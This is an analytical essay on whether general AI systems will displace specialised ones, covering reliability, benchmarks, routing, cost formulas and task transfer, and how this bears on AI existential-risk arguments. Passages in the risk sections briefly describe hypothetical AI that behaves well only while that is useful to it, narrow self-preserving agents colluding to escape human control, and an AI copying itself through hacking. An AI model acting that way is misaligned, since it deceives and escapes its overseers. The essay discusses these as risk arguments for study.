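# Would general AI displace specialised AI? Performance, reliability and adoption

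## The argument that general AI will displace specialised AI

A specialised AI system, also called narrow AI, is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess program, for example, plays chess, often better than any human, but does nothing else. A general AI system can do a wide range of tasks without being rebuilt for each. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, can draft a letter, explain a proof, write computer code and describe a photograph. Some general systems also work as agents, which means that they take a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools, instead of only answering questions.

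Some arguments about the dangers of AI assume that general AI will displace specialised AI. On this view, a sufficiently capable general system would do almost any job better than people or AI built only for that job, so almost everyone would end up using it. The assumption sounds reasonable and often goes undefended. It combines several claims about technology and buyers, some of which are much easier to support than others.

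The line between general and specialised AI is blurry. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as narrow AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes AlphaFold's successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models like it to related problems, such as predicting where small molecules will bind to a protein.

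Developers can also blur the line between general and specialised AI by adapting a general model for specialised use. Most of today's general systems rest on a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task or field. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general model fine-tuned on a large collection of radiological images. If a hospital replaced its old scan-reading software with such a model and used it only to read scans, it would have switched to a newer kind of AI but would still be using a specialised system.

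### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Highly capable general systems will exist before any AI catastrophe.
2. Those systems will outperform people and specialised systems overall, reliability included.
3. Users adopt what performs best.
4. So users will deploy general systems widely, and general systems will displace the alternatives.

In this debate, a catastrophe usually means that AI causes human extinction or leaves humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. The argument includes the claim about timing because general systems would need time to win customers in the market. They would not have that time if a cruder AI caused a catastrophe first.

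The claim about performance covers both capability and reliability. Capability is how often a system can succeed, or how hard a task it can do. Reliability is how consistent, robust and predictable the system is, and how limited the harm is when it fails. A program that solves difficult tax problems nine times out of ten is very capable, but it is not very reliable if its user cannot tell which answer is wrong and that answer bankrupts a client.

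Some definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) require it to outperform people. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines AGI as hypothetical future AI that is superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities and can do every kind of intellectual work much better than they can. This definition leaves open how AGI would compare with specialised AI, and that comparison is hard to separate from the one with people, because people can use specialised AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* includes the objection that the relevant rival to an advanced AI is a human equipped with the best available technology, including other AI systems. An accountant with excellent accounting software, for example, is harder to outperform than one with a pencil. A general system that outperforms unaided people may therefore still be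 far from outperforming people who use specialised AI.

The conclusion also has two parts, wide deployment and displacement. Wide deployment is regular use across many industries and tasks, beyond trials or use inside the developer. Displacement means that users give up specialised systems or human labour for a general system. A law firm that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps its specialised document-search tool adds to wide deployment without displacing anything. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. That is good evidence that general systems can spread quickly, but it doesn't show how many of those people stopped using another system or paying someone else.

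### The conditional and its antecedent

On reliability, the argument depends on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that users will deploy general systems widely if those systems are more reliable than the alternatives. The second is that general systems will be more reliable than the alternatives. One can accept either claim and reject the other.

The argument is conditional, so the common objection that general AI is too unreliable does not refute it. According to this objection, chatbots make up facts, agents lose their way in long tasks, and no sensible business would trust them with anything important. Even if all of that is true and stays true, it is only a good reason to think the argument's condition will not be met. Similarly, a town council can be right that lorries would use a new bridge if it opened, even if it never opens.

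People who raise the objection tend to rely on the same view of buyers as people who make the argument. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way of regulating AI developers, discusses accidents caused by hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. It suggests that these accidents have stayed small probably because unreliability slows adoption where the stakes are high, as in the core activities of the financial sector. It adds that a firm that solved hallucinations would gain a substantial competitive advantage. If customers stay away because a product is unreliable, fixing it should bring in at least some of them.

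The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about aircraft in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would not fly, so we would not see constant crashes.

However, these examples show that people avoid unreliable systems, whereas the conditional is about people adopting reliable ones. Reliability might be necessary for adoption but not sufficient. Carlsmith, for example, expected that self-driving cars would be quite safe by the time they were widely used, and perhaps "too safe", in the sense that they could have replaced human drivers earlier. If that is right, a system can go unused for some time after it becomes the better option.

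Public bodies might hold back from general AI for longer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, recommends that agencies choose a narrow tool wherever one is viable. It argues that a bounded task, defined data and measurable outputs make it practical to check a narrow tool's safety, whereas no comparable process exists for general-purpose AI. An agency that followed this advice could pass over a more reliable general system because nobody could demonstrate its reliability. The paper also acknowledges that often no narrow tool will be viable, because the training data do not exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much.

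So the conditional is plausible, with qualifications. The general system must be demonstrably more reliable, its price must be one users will pay, and the law must allow its use. Even then, adoption may lag.

The antecedent is a forecast about technology, so evidence about buyers has no bearing on it. As of early 2026, the record was uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe general systems that answer expert-level science questions yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Aguirre offers a reason to think that generality itself is part of the problem. A top chess program may play moves that no human could predict, but it will only play chess, whereas the range of things a general system might do is also unpredictable.

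Neither point shows that future general systems will be less reliable than specialised ones. If developers fix the failings of current products, objections based on those failings will no longer hold, and the conditional's antecedent will be true. Anyone who thinks unreliability will hold general AI back permanently needs a further argument that general systems cannot catch up.

How reliable an AI must be also depends on whether a person checks its output before it takes effect, as in augmentation, or not, as in automation. A lawyer who reads every clause of an AI's draft can tolerate a fairly high error rate, but a bank that lets an AI send payments unsupervised needs a lower one, because its failure cost, the loss from an error that nobody catches in time, is much larger. General systems could therefore become widespread as assistants well before they are reliable enough to work alone.

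### Where arguments about AI risk depend on it

Carlsmith's report contains one of the best-known arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, restates its six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build the relevant kind of AI (Possibility), and there are strong incentives to do so (Incentives). Building aligned systems, roughly those whose objectives match what people intend, is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (Alignment Difficulty). Some of the misaligned systems seek power over humans (Power-Seeking), the problem grows until humanity has lost all control (Disempowerment), and this loss is an existential catastrophe (Catastrophe). Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises hold at about 5%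 in 2021 and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022.

The idea that general AI will displace specialised AI matters most to the Incentives premise, the claim that if people can build "APS" systems, there will be strong incentives to build *and deploy* them. APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with advanced capability outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. An agentic planner uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

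Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect incentives to build AI that can plan and understand the wider situation, and puts the most weight on usefulness. Running a company or a research programme seems to require both abilities, so an AI that lacked them would be of limited help. Building planners may also be the cheapest way to automate many tasks, even some that don't strictly need planning. Finally, planning might emerge in sophisticated systems whether or not anyone wanted it. Carlsmith counts all three as incentives, and illustrates this use of the word with an example. If people will pay well for tables and flammable wood is the only material available, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants the flammability.

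The argument does not require general systems to outperform specialised ones at every task. The definition of advanced capability refers only to "some set of tasks", and Carlsmith states that a system with advanced capability can consist of many smaller systems interacting. For example, four AIs could together do a chief executive's long-term planning. One could propose plans, another could predict their effect on earnings, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth could break the chosen plan into smaller jobs. The combined system would plan strategically to increase the company's earnings, even though no single component has that goal. The Incentives premise could therefore hold in a world full of specialised components.

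Leonard Dung, co-author of the definition of AGI quoted earlier, has separately defended a related argument covering the period to 2100. Its second premise is that if humans can build AI that could permanently disempower humanity, someone will. Dung again argues from incentives, and from the number of actors who could respond to them. Automation is worth enormous sums, and military rivals have their own reasons to pursue it. Computing power gets cheaper and new algorithms are hard to keep secret, so many companies and governments can later build what only a few companies can build at first. Someone could build dangerous AI without intending to, because it is enough that many people want AI to be as powerful as possible.

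Dung's premise depends even less on the market than Carlsmith's, because it concerns only building a system and could be true even if that system never left the laboratory. It also does not depend on AGI, since Dung holds that AI superior to humans in only some important domains, such as military strategy or hacking, could be enough to disempower humanity.

The displacement argument would support both authors' arguments. If general systems outperformed everything else, the rewards for building them would be immense, and wide deployment would put them in many positions of influence. But neither argument depends on displacement, because the incentives to build general systems can be strong even if those systems don't take over the whole market. Strong incentives also don't determine what people do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that competition may push developers towards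 earlier deployment and less evaluation, but that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

Carlsmith's version also addresses unreliability. Carlsmith does not expect anyone to deploy an AI that is obviously useless or dangerous, and worries more about systems that behave well whenever doing so is useful to them. Such a system could seem reliable in everyday work and still be misaligned, so evidence that buyers insist on reliability is only partly reassuring.

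### If the argument fails

If the argument failed, AI would still spread, but how it spread would depend on which step was wrong. If general systems stayed unreliable, they would probably spread more slowly, starting with work in which mistakes do little harm or a person checks the output. If users often failed to adopt the systems that perform best, adoption would vary more between sectors, depending on each sector's laws, liability and purchasing rules.

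If specialised systems instead kept their lead in their own fields, AI would spread as many separate systems. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) expect something similar in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, and regard AGI as a flawed concept for describing the future of AI. In Eric Drexler's services model, restated in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, general intelligence is a property of flexible systems of AI services and need not take the form of a single agent.

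This last possibility matters most for arguments about risk. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), narrow systems can be more capable in their own domains than powerful generalist ones, and are unlikely to have the broad knowledge needed to escape human control. A world that relied on them might well be safer. However, the same paper warns that narrow AIs acting as self-preserving agents might collude and pool complementary skills. Even one system could do great damage if it specialised in the wrong thing. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that is highly skilled at hacking into new computers and copying itself.

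## What it means to outperform people and specialised systems

The second step of the argument claims that highly capable general systems will outperform people and specialised systems overall. This could mean at least four things:

- The general system has a higher average score across all tasks.
- It does better on every task.
- It does better on the task that a given user needs done.
- It has a better worst case.

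A system can satisfy some of these claims and fail others, so it matters which one the evidence supports.

*Universal Intelligence* (2007) takes the claim about averages to an extreme by defining an agent's intelligence as its expected reward summed over every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment has a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. On this measure, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below a very basic program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. That is a sensible ranking of general intelligence, but Deep Blue is still the better choice for winning at chess.

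The claim that a general AI does better on every task is far stronger. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AGI by a similar standard. The AI must outperform a representative rational player in at least one game and never do worse than that player in any game, and human experts must never judge its strategy to be below average. If the comparison is with specialised systems, a single chess program that still beats the general AI at chess would refute the claim.

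Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that users care about how reliable a model is at the task they face, but usually see only broad measures of its quality. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 metres, which is safe, and 8 metres, which is not. An engineer would report an average span of 5 metres. However, someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). The bridge is therefore unsuitable for a walker who needs that figure to be below 6 metres, even though the engineer's average is 5. How badly an average misleads real users depends on where their tasks fall.

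A better worst case can refer to a system's weakest task or to its worst errors within one task. Averages can hide a weak task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on ten equally weighted cognitive abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, got more than half the total marks despite scoring zero for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculates the result using several averages, which differ in how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. GPT-5 gets 58% on the ordinary average and 24% on Fourati's combined measure, which penalises uneven scores. It would get zero on the strictest average, which counts only the weakest ability.

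Even a system that performs well on every task can make serious errors. Two translation programs might each get 97% of clauses right, but one program's errors could be clumsy phrases while the other's reverse who owes money to whom.

The argument that general AI will displace specialised AI assumes that users adopt what performs best, so it requires the general system to be best at the user's own task. People who make the argument often show only that a general system does a huge range of things well, which supports a claim about its average performance. For a hospital that wants to read X-rays, the argument works only if the general system is the best at reading X-rays.

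### One general system against a set of specialised ones

Suppose one specialised system reads X-rays, another translates contracts and a third transcribes phone calls. They get 98%, 96% and 97% of cases right on their own tasks and score 0% on everything else. A general system scores 93%, 92% and 94% on the same three tasks. It also scores 80% on each of seven other tasks that no specialised system covers.

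| | Best single specialised system | All three specialised systems | General system | General system plus all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the three shared tasks | 32.7 | 97 | 93 | 97 |
| Average over all ten tasks | 9.8 | 29.1 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| Lowest score on any of the ten | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

On the three shared tasks, the general system averages 93%, while each specialised system averages about 32%. But the hospital, the law firm and the call centre would each get worse results if they switched to it. A company that needed all three tasks could use all three specialised systems and average 97%.

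Over all ten tasks, the general system beats even the full set of specialised systems, by 83.9% to 29.1%. Its lead comes entirely from tasks that only it can do, since it is 4 points behind on the three that both can do. The size of the lead also depends on weighting all ten tasks equally. The specialised set would have the higher average if the three shared tasks, in equal amounts, made up more than about 95% of a company's work.

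A company that does all ten tasks could keep its specialised systems and use the general system for everything else, which would raise its average to 85.1%. General AI would then have spread to another company without displacing anything. The company might still decide that the extra 1.2 points are not worth the cost of running three more systems, but it would then be choosing the general system to reduce costs, even though the combination performs better.

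### Knowing which system to use

The benefit of having several systems depends on how well users can choose between them. For example, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested three general models on 615 questions from business school cases, in subjects ranging from accounting to negotiation. An AI judge marked each answer against a checklist based on the instructor's own solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, GPT-5.4 87.2% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6%. Choosing the best of the three answers to each question gave 92.8%.

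Reaching that second figure requires knowing which of the three models gave the best answer. The researchers knew because they had already marked all three answers. A manager with a new problem would need some other way to tell. Choosing an answer at random would be worse than always using Claude.

Claude had the highest score overall, but GPT-5.4 beat it in seven of the 16 subjects with at least five questions, including economics and marketing. Based on the subject scores, the manager could have added only about half a point to Claude's total by using the best model for each subject, far less than the 4.5 points available from choosing perfectly. Even half a point is optimistic, because it means picking each subject's winner after seeing the results.

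Routers, the software that chooses between models, have the same difficulty. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best methods fell between 10.6 and 29.4 percentage points short of an "oracle", an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will answer correctly. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) tested eight small open models and found that the best usable router captured only 7.5% to 14.4% of the possible gain. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models, reports that several recent routers, including widely used commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

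Choosing between models is easier when their strengths depend on the type of task. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) gave 14 models 294 questions of seven types, such as mathematics, coding and extracting facts from documents. The best single model answered 245 correctly, and choosing the right model for every question would have raised this to 274. Assigning one model to each type of task gave 266, or 21 of the 29 possible extra answers. Lee chose the assignments using the same questions used to test them, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

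Some of the gain from perfect choices is also luck. Lee ran the whole test twice with identical settings, and about 5% of the results changed between right and wrong. Taking the best of several noisy scores tends to favour lucky ones, a bias that *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls the "optimizer's curse" and tries to correct. The 92.8% in the business test may therefore be somewhat too high even as a ceiling.

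All of these studies compare general models with one another. The models' abilities overlap heavily, so it is hard to predict which one will do best on a given question. The choice between specialised systems is often obvious because they do different tasks, such as reading X-rays or translating contracts. The 97% in the worked example is therefore a realistic score for a set of specialised systems, as long as each piece of work clearly belongs to one of them.

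### Subtracting generality

One way to find out what generality contributes is to imagine replacing a general system with separate systems that together have all its abilities, each to the same standard, and ask whether users would lose anything.

Specialised systems would lose nothing by being narrow on tasks with clear boundaries. Being able to translate contracts would not make a radiology department's software better at reading scans. Many arguments for general AI are really arguments for particular abilities, such as mathematical reasoning or planning a long project, which separate systems could in principle provide. A single system might be cheaper to build and maintain than many, but that would not make its results better.

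New tasks are harder to deal with. *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of a change to the rules of chess. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A set of specialised systems has the same problem with any task that none of them covers. Counting learning new tasks as one of the abilities the imaginary set must include would put a general system in the set, since a system that can learn almost any task is general.

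Other tasks require combining results from several specialised systems. An insurer assessing an injury claim might need to read an X-ray, translate a policy written in a foreign language and transcribe a phone call. Three excellent specialised systems could do all of that, and the insurer could still miss that the caller complained about the left leg while the X-ray shows a broken right one. A person or another system has to put the results together, which takes a fairly broad understanding of all three.

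The answer to the subtraction test therefore depends on what generality means. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which grades agents by the number and diversity of the tasks they master. Separate systems could match a general one on this breadth, but they would have to become more general themselves to match its ability to take on unfamiliar work or combine different skills. This advantage matters much more to a user whose work keeps changing than to one who does the same task every day.

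### Which humans?

The claim that an AI outperforms humans is just as ambiguous, because it could refer to humans with different levels of skill and different tools. Suppose an AI prepares 90 out of 100 tax returns correctly, while a typical tax preparer gets 80 right, an expert 88 and an expert with good tax software 94. An expert with both the software and the AI gets 97 right. The AI outperforms the typical preparer and the unaided expert, but a firm whose experts already use the software would get worse results by replacing them with the AI.

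Researchers have chosen very different human baselines. *Defining AI Agents* also sets out a scale by Morris and colleagues, on which a "competent" AI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" AI the 90th and an "exceptional" AI the 99th, while a "superhuman" AI outperforms everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues instead compare AI with one well-educated adult, and explicitly not with the combined skills of all such adults. They add that their score does not directly predict automation. This caution is sensible because most well-educated adults are bad at preparing other people's tax returns, so an AI could match them and still be useless to a tax firm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a much higher baseline, describing superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of humans.

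The four meanings of "outperform" also apply to comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that AI systems tested in 2025 did not match a well-educated adult, because the standard requires matching the adult across the full range of abilities and the systems' abilities were very uneven. The same systems were far better than most adults at some individual tasks.

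Careful experimenters have to settle these details in advance. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, uses a demanding baseline. It recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same time limit and computing budget as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts could have an AI write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An AI that beat this baseline would have outperformed very good researchers with partial AI help, but not necessarily the same researchers with full access to AI, which is how many of them would now work.

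If a test reports only an "expert score", readers can't tell how many people took part, what their qualifications were or how the developers recruited them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who use a human baseline to report these details.

The hardest people for an AI to outperform are those who use it themselves. They would never do worse than the AI alone if they accepted its answer whenever it was better than theirs, but they don't always know when it is. Gans cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. An AI working alone could therefore outperform an expert who uses it but repeatedly rejects its answers.

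If experts using the AI do best, a firm that wants the best results will keep experts and have them use the AI. But it may need fewer of them. If one expert checking the AI's drafts can do the work of four, the firm could let three go, even though the AI alone never outperformed an expert using it.

### Which claim displacement requires

To displace specialised AI, a general system must do better on the task a given user has. The comparison should be with the best alternative available to that user, which might be a specialised system, a person with good software or a person using the general system as an assistant.

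A higher average score is neither necessary nor sufficient to give users of specialised systems a performance reason to switch to a general one. The general system in the worked example averages 83.9% over ten tasks, but nobody has a performance reason to replace a specialised system with it. If it scored 99% on the three shared tasks and only 10% on the other seven, its average would fall to 36.7%, but the hospital, the law firm and the call centre would all have a reason to switch.

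A general system that did better on every task would be enough for most users, but displacement doesn't require that much. General systems could displace nearly all specialised ones even if chess players kept their chess programs. Better worst-case performance matters most to users for whom failure has serious consequences. For them, a system that is right slightly more often but occasionally makes a disastrous mistake may not be better at the task.

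Users sometimes switch to a product that performs slightly worse because it is cheaper or more convenient, so general systems could displace specialised ones without outperforming them. Anyone who argues instead that users will adopt general systems because those systems perform best has to show that they do so on most of the individual tasks that people now give to specialised systems or to one another.

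## Why one general system could replace many specialised ones

A general system could displace specialised ones by being cheaper or by being better at individual tasks. Sharing development costs across many tasks makes it cheaper. Breadth might also make it better, because skills can carry over from one task to another, some tasks have too little data for a dedicated system, and a single system can do work that spans several tasks without handing it over to another system.

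### Shared development cost

Developers who train a separate system for every task have to teach each one the same basics. For example, a contract translator, a legal search tool and an insurance chatbot all have to process English. A developer can instead train one foundation model on English and then adapt it to each task.

Whether this saves money depends on the number of tasks. Let F be the cost of building the general system, a the cost of adapting it to each task, and S the cost of building each specialised system. For n tasks, the general route costs F + na and the specialised route costs nS. The general route is cheaper when

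n > F/(S − a).

This assumes that adapting the general system costs less than building a specialised one (a < S). Otherwise, the general route never pays for itself.

Suppose it costs $1 trillion to build a specialised system for any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving. A general system costs $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For one task, either approach costs $1 trillion. For ten tasks, the general system costs $1.009 trillion, while ten specialised systems cost $10 trillion.

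This example strongly favours the general route because it assumes a general system costs slightly less to build than a single specialised one. In practice, many specialised systems cost a tiny fraction of what a leading general model costs. If F is $1 billion, a is $5 million and S is $25 million, the threshold is 50 tasks.

| Number of tasks | General route | Specialised route |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.05 billion | $0.25 billion |
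| 50 | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 200 | $2 billion | $5 billion |

The threshold is very sensitive to the gap between S and a. If developers of specialised systems cut S to $10 million, which they could do by starting from a foundation model that someone else has already trained, the threshold rises from 50 tasks to 200. The customer would still end up with a specialised system, like the hospital's fine-tuned model that only reads scans. Shared costs are therefore a strong reason to expect general foundation models, but a weaker one to expect general products.

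The formula applies to a developer deciding what to build. Most customers don't have 50 tasks, but they don't need to, because the developer can spread F across all its customers. A customer who already owns a good specialised system has also paid S, so switching saves money only if the general system is cheaper to run. On cost, general systems therefore have a better chance of winning new tasks than of displacing software that already works.

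### Why the costs suggest a sudden wave of automation

If every task cost $1 trillion to automate, companies would start with the most profitable ones and reach the rest only as the economy grew rich enough to pay for them. Automation would spread gradually, perhaps over decades, and a task worth $20 billion might never be worth automating.

With the general route, by contrast, nobody automates anything until someone has spent $999 billion. After that, any task worth more than $1 billion is worth automating, including the $20 billion task. The economy could then go quickly from almost no automation to almost complete automation.

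This inference holds only if most of the cost is shared across tasks. If adapting the general system to each task cost $200 billion instead of $1 billion, companies would again have to automate the most valuable tasks first and the others later.

A sudden wave of automation also depends on generality arriving all at once, and so far it has come in degrees. GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was more general still. Each new model might make another batch of tasks cheap to automate. If a model able to automate almost everything needed 100,000 times as much computing power to train as one able to automate a few valuable tasks, developers would probably release many models in between. Automation could then spread only as fast as they scaled up training.

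High shared costs would also concentrate the industry, since only a few firms could afford to build the best foundation models. Even if the finished products were specialised, as in Drexler's services model, most of them would be built on the same few models. A flaw in one of those models could then appear in hospitals, banks and factories at the same time.

### Transfer between tasks

Transfer might make a general system better at reading X-rays, which sharing costs does not. Transfer means that learning one task improves performance on another, as learning Spanish makes it easier to learn Italian. When learning one task worsens performance on another, the effect is called negative transfer.

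*Vintix II* (2026) compared a model trained on ten kinds of control problem with models trained on just one kind. All the models were the same size and were trained on the same amount of data for each kind of problem. The broad model matched or beat the narrow ones overall. On the training tasks in Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm problems, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the model trained on Meta-World alone. The gain was smaller on the training tasks in the Industrial Benchmark, which simulates the control of industrial equipment. There the broad model scored 0.99 and the narrow one 0.94. The broad model had far more training data in total, so it also took more computation to train than any narrow model.

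*Vero* (2026) trained image-reading models on one type of task at a time and tested each of them on six types. Training on one type often failed to improve performance on the others or made it worse. With one base model, scores for describing images and following instructions fell by 6.9 to 13.9 points. Some types did help others. For example, training on spatial problems raised the same base model's scores in science and mathematics by 6.6 points. When the researchers trained on a diverse mix of tasks, the declines disappeared.

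*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models. Training on any of four other areas, including mathematics and coding, did not improve a model's use of software tools, but those areas did help once the training also included examples of tool use. The study also found that training one model on everything together took less computing time than training separate models and merging them, and gave comparable results. Breadth seems to help most when the training mix includes the task the user cares about.

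Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect specialisation to win, emphasise negative transfer, which can occur when tasks compete for a model's limited capacity or pull its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in conflicting directions. They note that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, and see this as a sign that sharing all parameters across tasks has limits. They may be right about the engineering, but a model built this way is still a single system that does a wide range of tasks, so its success would not help the developers of separate specialised systems.

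Training a model for a speciality does not guarantee that it will perform better in that speciality. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026), specialist models typically did no better in their own fields than general models with the same architecture.

### A theorem about generalists

These experiments tested particular models, whereas *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a theorem, "Generalist advantage", about what an ideal model would do.

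The theorem is about which distinctions a model needs to make. Suppose farmers want to predict how fast crops will grow, and sailors want to predict how long voyages will take. A model trained only for farmers can treat two days with the same rainfall but different winds as identical without making its predictions any worse. A model trained for both groups has to track wind as well as rain.

Language models learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, and training penalises them when they give a low probability to what comes next. Part of this penalty is unavoidable, because even someone who knew every relevant fact could not predict every word. The rest is called excess loss. Dalla Riva shows that, for a model that makes the best use of what it has encoded, excess loss comes entirely from treating situations as identical when the training data distinguish them.

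The theorem shows that if one model with fixed parameters has zero excess loss on an equal mix of several tasks, it also has zero excess loss on each task separately, so no specialist can beat it at any of them. If the model missed a distinction that mattered to sailors, for example, it would have some excess loss on the sailing part of the mix, and its total could not be zero. The theorem also shows that a specialist does worse than this ideal generalist on any other task that needs a distinction the specialist ignores.

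This supports displacement less than the theorem's name suggests. The ideal generalist only matches the ideal specialist on the farmers' task, though it does better on sailing, which the farmers didn't ask for. If real systems behaved like this, farmers would choose between them on price or convenience, since both would predict crops equally well.

Real models may not meet the theorem's assumptions. A model might be too small to keep every distinction its tasks require, which would make some excess loss inevitable. Even if the average excess loss is close to zero, the excess loss on one task can be large. If the average over ten tasks is 0.1, nine tasks could have no excess loss and the tenth could have 1.0.

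A model can also encode a distinction but fail to use it when answering. Dalla Riva calls the resulting loss the "decoding gap". Step-by-step reasoning can reduce this gap, but it cannot recover a distinction the model never encoded.

Fine-tuning causes a different problem because it changes the model's parameters for each task, while the theorem covers only a single fixed model. This makes the theorem hard to combine with the cost argument, in which adapting a general system often means fine-tuning it. A general system adapted only through instructions or examples in a prompt could still meet the assumption of a fixed model, because its parameters don't change.

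Finally, the theorem describes the best result a model could achieve, but does not show that training will achieve it. Dalla Riva tested the wider theory on tiny models, using texts such as translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto*. The predicted generalist advantage still needs testing in commercial systems.

In *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, Stiles and Wornell (2026) study systems that compress each input, such as a photograph, into a limited number of bits and so cannot keep everything. Suppose the input has 16 independent features and the limit is 16 bits. A generalist uses one bit for each feature, while a specialist that keeps only four features can use four bits for each and record them much more precisely.

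If those four features are more useful than average for the tasks people need done, the specialist does better when the limit on bits is low. As the limit rises, the generalist's losses shrink towards zero, but the specialist always lacks the other 12 features. If any of the tasks depend on those features, the generalist eventually overtakes the specialist.

The limit in this result is the amount of information kept about each input, so the result does not show that larger models favour generalists. The generalist also overtakes the specialist only if the specialist is missing something useful. If a hospital's work depended on only those four features, the formulas imply that the specialist would stay ahead at every limit, although its lead would eventually become negligible.

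### Tasks with too little data

For some tasks, nobody has enough data to train a specialised system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives the examples of designing a good railway system and being an effective chief executive. There have been many chief executives, but there is no reliable record of millions of comparable decisions and how each one turned out.

Carlsmith suggests that most useful tasks may lack large amounts of training data. If so, the only practical way to automate them might be to train a broad system that can learn new tasks from very few examples. In an early example of this approach, OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, to predict text of all kinds and later fine-tuned it for particular tasks such as coding.

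In the cost formula, S is effectively infinite for a task without enough data. The general route is then cheaper even for one task, as long as the general system can learn it and the task is worth the expense.

There is some evidence that training can improve performance on work it did not cover. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) trained an openly available model on 363 long tasks that required software tools but no software engineering. The model's scores on two software-engineering tests still rose by 5.8 and 2.8 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the model picked up ways of working that are useful in other tasks. This is encouraging for general systems, but it does not show that a model could learn to run a company this way, and the model had probably seen a lot of code before this training.

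Carlsmith's argument supports generality directly. A broad model that only advised engineers about railways would benefit from its generality as much as one that ordered track. The argument supports agency only with the further claim that the best way to produce a fast learner might be to train agents that plan, for instance by having many of them interact in a simulated world. Carlsmith presents this only as a possibility, and warns that people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities an AI will need for a task. For example, one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether systems like GPT-3 did any.

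The argument is also more about how developers train systems than what customers use. Carlsmith notes that a general agent could become quite specialised once it had learned its job. If no specialised system exists for a task, a general one can displace only the people who do it now.

### Joined-up work

The insurer in the earlier example missed that the phone call and the X-ray were about different legs. A general system that handled both would be more likely to detect the mismatch.

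Carlsmith makes the same point about personal assistants, that it is easier to have one than separate ones for email, scheduling, travel and research. If a client writes to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, one assistant can change the calendar, rebook the flight and update the briefing notes. Four assistants would have to pass the new date to one another, along with less obvious details, such as the client's wish to finish before lunch.

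Small risks of failure at each handover add up. If each handover goes smoothly 98% of the time, and failures are independent, all ten handovers in a job will go smoothly only about 82% of the time.

A single assistant can lose track of details between steps too, so removing handovers does not remove all of these errors. Handovers also give a person or another system a natural place to check the work. Carlsmith points out that people can perform or oversee some of the steps in a modular system, though they may come under pressure to step aside as AI gets faster.

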